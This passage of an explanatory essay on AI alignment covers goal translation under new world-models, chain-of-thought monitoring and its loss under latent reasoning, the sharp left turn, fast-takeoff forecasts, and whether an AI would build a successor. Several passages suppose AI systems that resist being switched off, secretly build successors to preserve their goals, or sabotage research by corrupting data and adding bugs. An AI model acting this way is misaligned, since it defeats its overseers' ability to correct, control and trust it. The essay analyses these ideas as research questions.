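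An agent like AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal refers only to its own inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in that the agent might learn to manipulate.

He proposed translating the goal instead, and tested the idea on a simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, it can see when it is at either end, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost square. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

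De Blanc's program searched for the translation that made the two models match as closely as possible. If the agent translates its position from the new model into the old one, predicts the effect of a step there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same result as predicting the step in the new model. In symbols, φ⁻¹*T*₀φ should be close to *T*₁, where *T*₀ and *T*₁ describe the effect of a step in the old and new models and φ translates from new to old. The same has to work in the other direction, and the translation should also preserve what the agent sees. The table shows the best translation the program found, with values rounded. The last column applies it to the goal of standing on the third square, which de Blanc did not consider.

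| Square in the new model | Matching square in the old model | Value if the goal was square 4 | Value if the goal was square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The right result for the other goal is less clear, because its target in the old corridor was both the third square from the left and the second from the right. In the new corridor these are different squares, and the translation favors the second from the right. If the programmer had meant "the third door from the entrance" and the entrance was on the left, the agent would now go to the wrong door. The goal as first written did not specify which square was meant, because both descriptions fit the same square in the old model.

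De Blanc's program also got stuck at several local optima, and he kept the best result of ten runs. He called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

Present AI systems don't store their goals as values for each state of the world, but many of their safeguards similarly depend on concepts. For example, a monitor might check every message one agent sends to another. If a redesign replaces those messages with a single shared memory, the monitor will report no violations because it has nothing to check.

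### Reasoning that people can read

One widely used safeguard depends on the architecture. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI model can read this text and flag signs of bad intentions, so that developers can block or investigate the action. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, report that models that misbehave often state their plan openly, with phrases such as "Let's hack". They consider such monitoring especially valuable because methods for reading a network's internal numbers still need research breakthroughs before they can reliably oversee AI agents.

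The text is useful partly because a transformer needs it for long reasoning. A transformer processes each word in a series of layers, and information flows from earlier layers to later ones. To send a result from the last layer back to the first, it has to write a word and read it. A network with 100 layers that does one step of reasoning in each needs ten passes for a chain of 1,000 steps, so it has to write at least nine words along the way. The text is usually readable because the model first learned to write from people, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this.

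Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues think this habit is less dependable than a model's need to reason in writing, and they warn that some harmful actions may take little reasoning. Harmless-looking text is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe.

A different design could remove the need for text. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself instead of turning them into words. Developers might find this attractive because the numbers can hold far more information. One word from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a list of 4,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 64,000 bits. Korbak and colleagues cite such research models from 2024 and 2025 and warn that they might not have to put any of their thoughts into words. Outsiders often can't tell how much a leading model of 2026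 depends on readable text, because companies publish few details of their designs.

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider those results when deciding whether to train or release it. They also recommend that developers document their reasons for releasing any model whose new architecture has no readable reasoning. However, they warn that a firm promise to preserve written reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods. More than twenty of the authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, but they wrote as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit those companies to its recommendations.

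Later work has made the recommendations more practical. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes using an ordinary language model to score a model's chain of thought for legibility, meaning whether a reader can follow it, and coverage, meaning whether it includes the reasoning behind the answer. Regular scoring could reveal a slow decline, which can happen without any redesign. For example, more reinforcement learning may cause a model's text to drift away from normal English. The method would not work on a model that didn't write out its reasoning.

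*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate such a model's hidden reasoning into text. People would then have to trust the translation without being able to read the original. Korbak and colleagues mention hybrid designs that do some of their reasoning internally and some in text.

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in August 2026 examines a model's internal activity, so it might still work if the model stopped writing out its reasoning. But engineers would have to adapt it to the internals of each new design.

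### The sharp left turn

Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, argues that a more capable system won't reliably keep the good behaviour of its predecessors. He expects that at some point an AI will begin to work well in fields far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and become powerful enough to threaten the whole world. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's alignment, the match between its aims and what people intended, will not carry over with its abilities.

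His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and apes evolved hunger and sexual desire because these helped them survive and reproduce. When their descendants became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they kept these desires rather than adopting reproduction as their overall goal, and they invented contraception.

Soares explains the difference by arguing that many kinds of task reward the same accurate ways of thinking, so different training programmes all push a system towards them. Nothing pushes it as strongly towards the goals its developers prefer.

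He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AI systems in games and simulations. They learn to follow instructions, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes far more capable. It still reasons well in new situations, but it loses its trained willingness to be switched off because it now understands that being switched off would prevent it from achieving its aims.

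This could happen without a new architecture, and Soares regards recursive self-improvement as only one way it could come about. Soares and Bensinger think a self-improving system would probably be even harder to understand and align. In their view, a small step that produced a large gain would also be dangerous.

Critics reply that natural selection is a poor model for AI development, because it couldn't foresee the problem or adjust its methods. Soares accepts that people have a better chance than natural selection did, but doesn't think current proposals are good enough. Others cite Christiano's case for continuous progress, under which the problem would appear in weaker systems first. Soares answers that the arrival of humans broke sharply with earlier trends.

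Some researchers claim the reverse, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. This is plausible if judging is easier than doing, because a system could then recognise a harmful plan long before it could invent one, though it would still have to care about avoiding harm. Byrnes reviews the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse* and traces part of it to different assumptions about how much people supervise the AI and how much it acts on its own. He ends up mostly pessimistic.

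The evidence so far doesn't settle whether safeguards carry over. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, the interviewer was surprised that the coding agent Claude Code had become so capable while remaining friendly and open to correction. This is some evidence against the idea that good behaviour breaks down as soon as ability rises. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 despite their training. Neither case involved a leap as large as the one Soares describes.

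Soares said in advance that good behaviour before the sharp turn would not reassure him, and he admits that this leaves sceptics little to test. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, or perhaps AI systems that passed certain levels of ability without a sharp turn. His argument is a good reason not to treat past behaviour as proof that a system will stay aligned, but it doesn't show that alignment will fail.

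### A new kind of AI with little warning

Byrnes expects the dangerous change to come from a new kind of AI. He doubts that language models will ever be able to found and run a large company without human help. He thinks people will instead discover a fairly simple learning algorithm like the one in the human brain. He cites the brain as evidence that such an algorithm exists, because its single basic design enabled people to invent farming, science and computers.

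Byrnes believes most of the difficulty in building a brain-like system comes before the approach looks important. Language models gain useful abilities quickly by imitating human text, but he expects a brain-like system to learn mostly from scratch, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more. He estimates that it would take between zero and 30 person-years of research to get from a system that seems irrelevant to one that outperforms people in nearly every field. He thinks this transition would take no more than about two years and could happen within a single training run.

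If he is right, many current safeguards would not carry over. He guesses that training would need only about one gaming graphics card, so tens of thousands of people or groups could do it, and rules for giant data centres would have little effect. The system might also become superintelligent before its developers had finished exploring what it could do, so there would be no earlier release to learn from. He thinks a group far ahead of the others could go slowly if it kept its methods secret, but that this would realistically gain only months. Researchers would therefore have to prepare alignment methods and sealed tests while the new approach still seemed unimportant.

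Byrnes's forecast doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because people could make the critical redesign themselves. An AI good at AI research could then speed up development, but he thinks the most important change would already have happened.

The usual objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that promise huge profits, but he cites exceptions such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He adds that a problem can stay unsolved for a long time and still have a simple answer. In the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader argues that much of Christiano's case for gradual progress also applies to other kinds of AI, and that Byrnes doesn't answer it convincingly. Another doubts that the brain supports Byrnes's conclusion, because biological networks work so differently from artificial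 ones.

The history of AI research only partly supports Byrnes's view. The transformer shows that a new design can make old trends useless as a guide, but it took years of refinement and ever larger training runs before it had its full effect, so people had time to study it. Byrnes replies that language models depend heavily on data and computing power and that a brain-like system would not.

He also predicted that language models would remain ordinary research aids, like search engines. That looks less likely now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, though always under human supervision. If language models can find the next design themselves, the laboratories that run them may get more warning than he expects.

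### Learning from the systems in between

Ord warns that if self-improvement leads to larger jumps in ability between releases, society will lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause. Suppose a company's models double in ability with each release. The company releases models with 2, 4 and 8 times the original ability before it reaches 16. If it jumps straight to 16, nobody outside the company uses those three models, and any failures they would have shown may first appear in a much more powerful system.

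Ord's point is more about how much ability a change adds than how large the change is. A new architecture that started out weak and improved over several years would still give people intermediate systems to study, while a minor change that produced a huge gain would not. He mentions limiting how much ability can rise each month and requiring pauses at set levels as possible responses.

Developers could also create some intermediate systems on purpose by training a new design at several sizes and testing saved copies from different stages of training. This would help, but a small model may lack the abilities that make the large one dangerous, and a sealed test can't reproduce everything that happens when millions of people use a system. If Soares is right, even a complete series of weaker systems could give false reassurance.

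### The case for a redesign

Keeping the present architecture has drawbacks too. Nobody chose it for being easy to inspect, and its main safety advantage, readable reasoning, is partly an accident of how transformers work. A new architecture could make inspection a requirement. Engineers might divide the system into parts, strictly limit what each part can send to the others, and prove that no other information gets through. The proof wouldn't reveal the system's motives, but engineers would know where to look for them. Yudkowsky's early work on seed AI started from a similar hope.

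A redesign could also remove old faults, including workarounds that built up over many small changes and that developers are afraid to alter. A new base model would probably also stop hidden traits from spreading through subliminal learning, though the old model's data could still pass on a fault in some more ordinary way. But the developers would also lose any good behaviour they had failed to write down or test for.

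The clearest advantage of a single redesign is more time for review. A laboratory with 1,000 days of expert work a year for safety reviews could spend four days on each of 250 changes, or all 1,000 on one redesign. The reviewers can also compare the redesign with the old system, which stays in service until they finish. But extra time only helps if they know what to look for, and the commercial pressure to release a much better system may be strong.

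Byrnes is wary of promises that a new design will be safer. He says nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful already describes their work in safety terms such as "controllability", "robustness" and "interpretability". He considers most of them sincere but mistaken. A design that is easy to understand in a small demonstration can be opaque at full scale, so claims that a design is safer need testing on a model capable enough to be useful.

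A safer design would also have to compete with transformers that developers have tuned for years. If it needed ten times as much computing power to reach the same performance, few companies would choose it unless regulators required it or customers paid for the extra safety.

### Whether an AI would want a successor

An AI would face the problem of carrying goals over to a new system, just as its developers would. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that this gives a capable AI a reason not to improve itself. He first published the idea in 2023. He notes that words such as "want" and "fear" can be read as metaphors for how such a system would act.

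In one thought experiment, an AI that makes paper clips has learned during training to value bending metal into clips. It could build a more capable successor and train it on the same reward, but the successor might find that casting clips from molten metal is faster and learn to value casting instead. From the first AI's point of view, the successor would waste metal on the wrong thing and might destroy its creator to stop it from interfering. Copying the first AI's goal directly would be difficult, because the goal is spread across billions of weights that the AI can't read any better than people can. Even a system that worked from proofs would face the Löb problem when it tried to trust its successor.

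Salib thinks an AI will probably be able to understand this danger before it can improve itself, and to improve itself before it can align a successor. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while at roughly human ability, if AI systems can influence it. If alignment turns out to be easier than self-improvement, AI systems could improve themselves without hesitation, but people would probably have solved alignment by then too. On the Lawfare podcast, he said the danger of recursive self-improvement should be "somewhat lower" if awareness of the risk comes first.

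Salib's argument works best against radical redesigns. An AI could still add tools, gather knowledge or run on faster chips without much risk to its goals, and it could test each change before making the next. Salib replies that even a large increase in speed might change a system's priorities. He also points out that copies can become rivals if, for example, each one values only the metal it bends itself. But an AI could switch off its copies after each task, and many small improvements might together take it well beyond human ability. If so, an AI that accepted Salib's reasoning could keep improving itself, though it would prefer small steps to large ones.

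An AI might also take the risk because the alternative is worse. Suppose it expects its developers to replace it within a year with a model that has a 5 per cent chance of sharing its goals. If it could secretly build a successor with a 30 per cent chance of sharing them, it would have a reason to do so, even though that successor would probably not share its goals either.

The hesitation may also matter little while people make the decisions. AI systems already do a growing share of the work on their own successors because developers ask them to. Salib's argument concerns systems that act on their own goals, and he accepts that people could push AI past human level without any self-improvement. He suggests that AI systems might then try to stop them, for instance by corrupting research data or adding bugs to code, and that this might save humanity from superintelligence. Developers would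 have to treat such interference as sabotage, since they couldn't tell whether the system was preventing a dangerous successor or protecting itself from a safer one.
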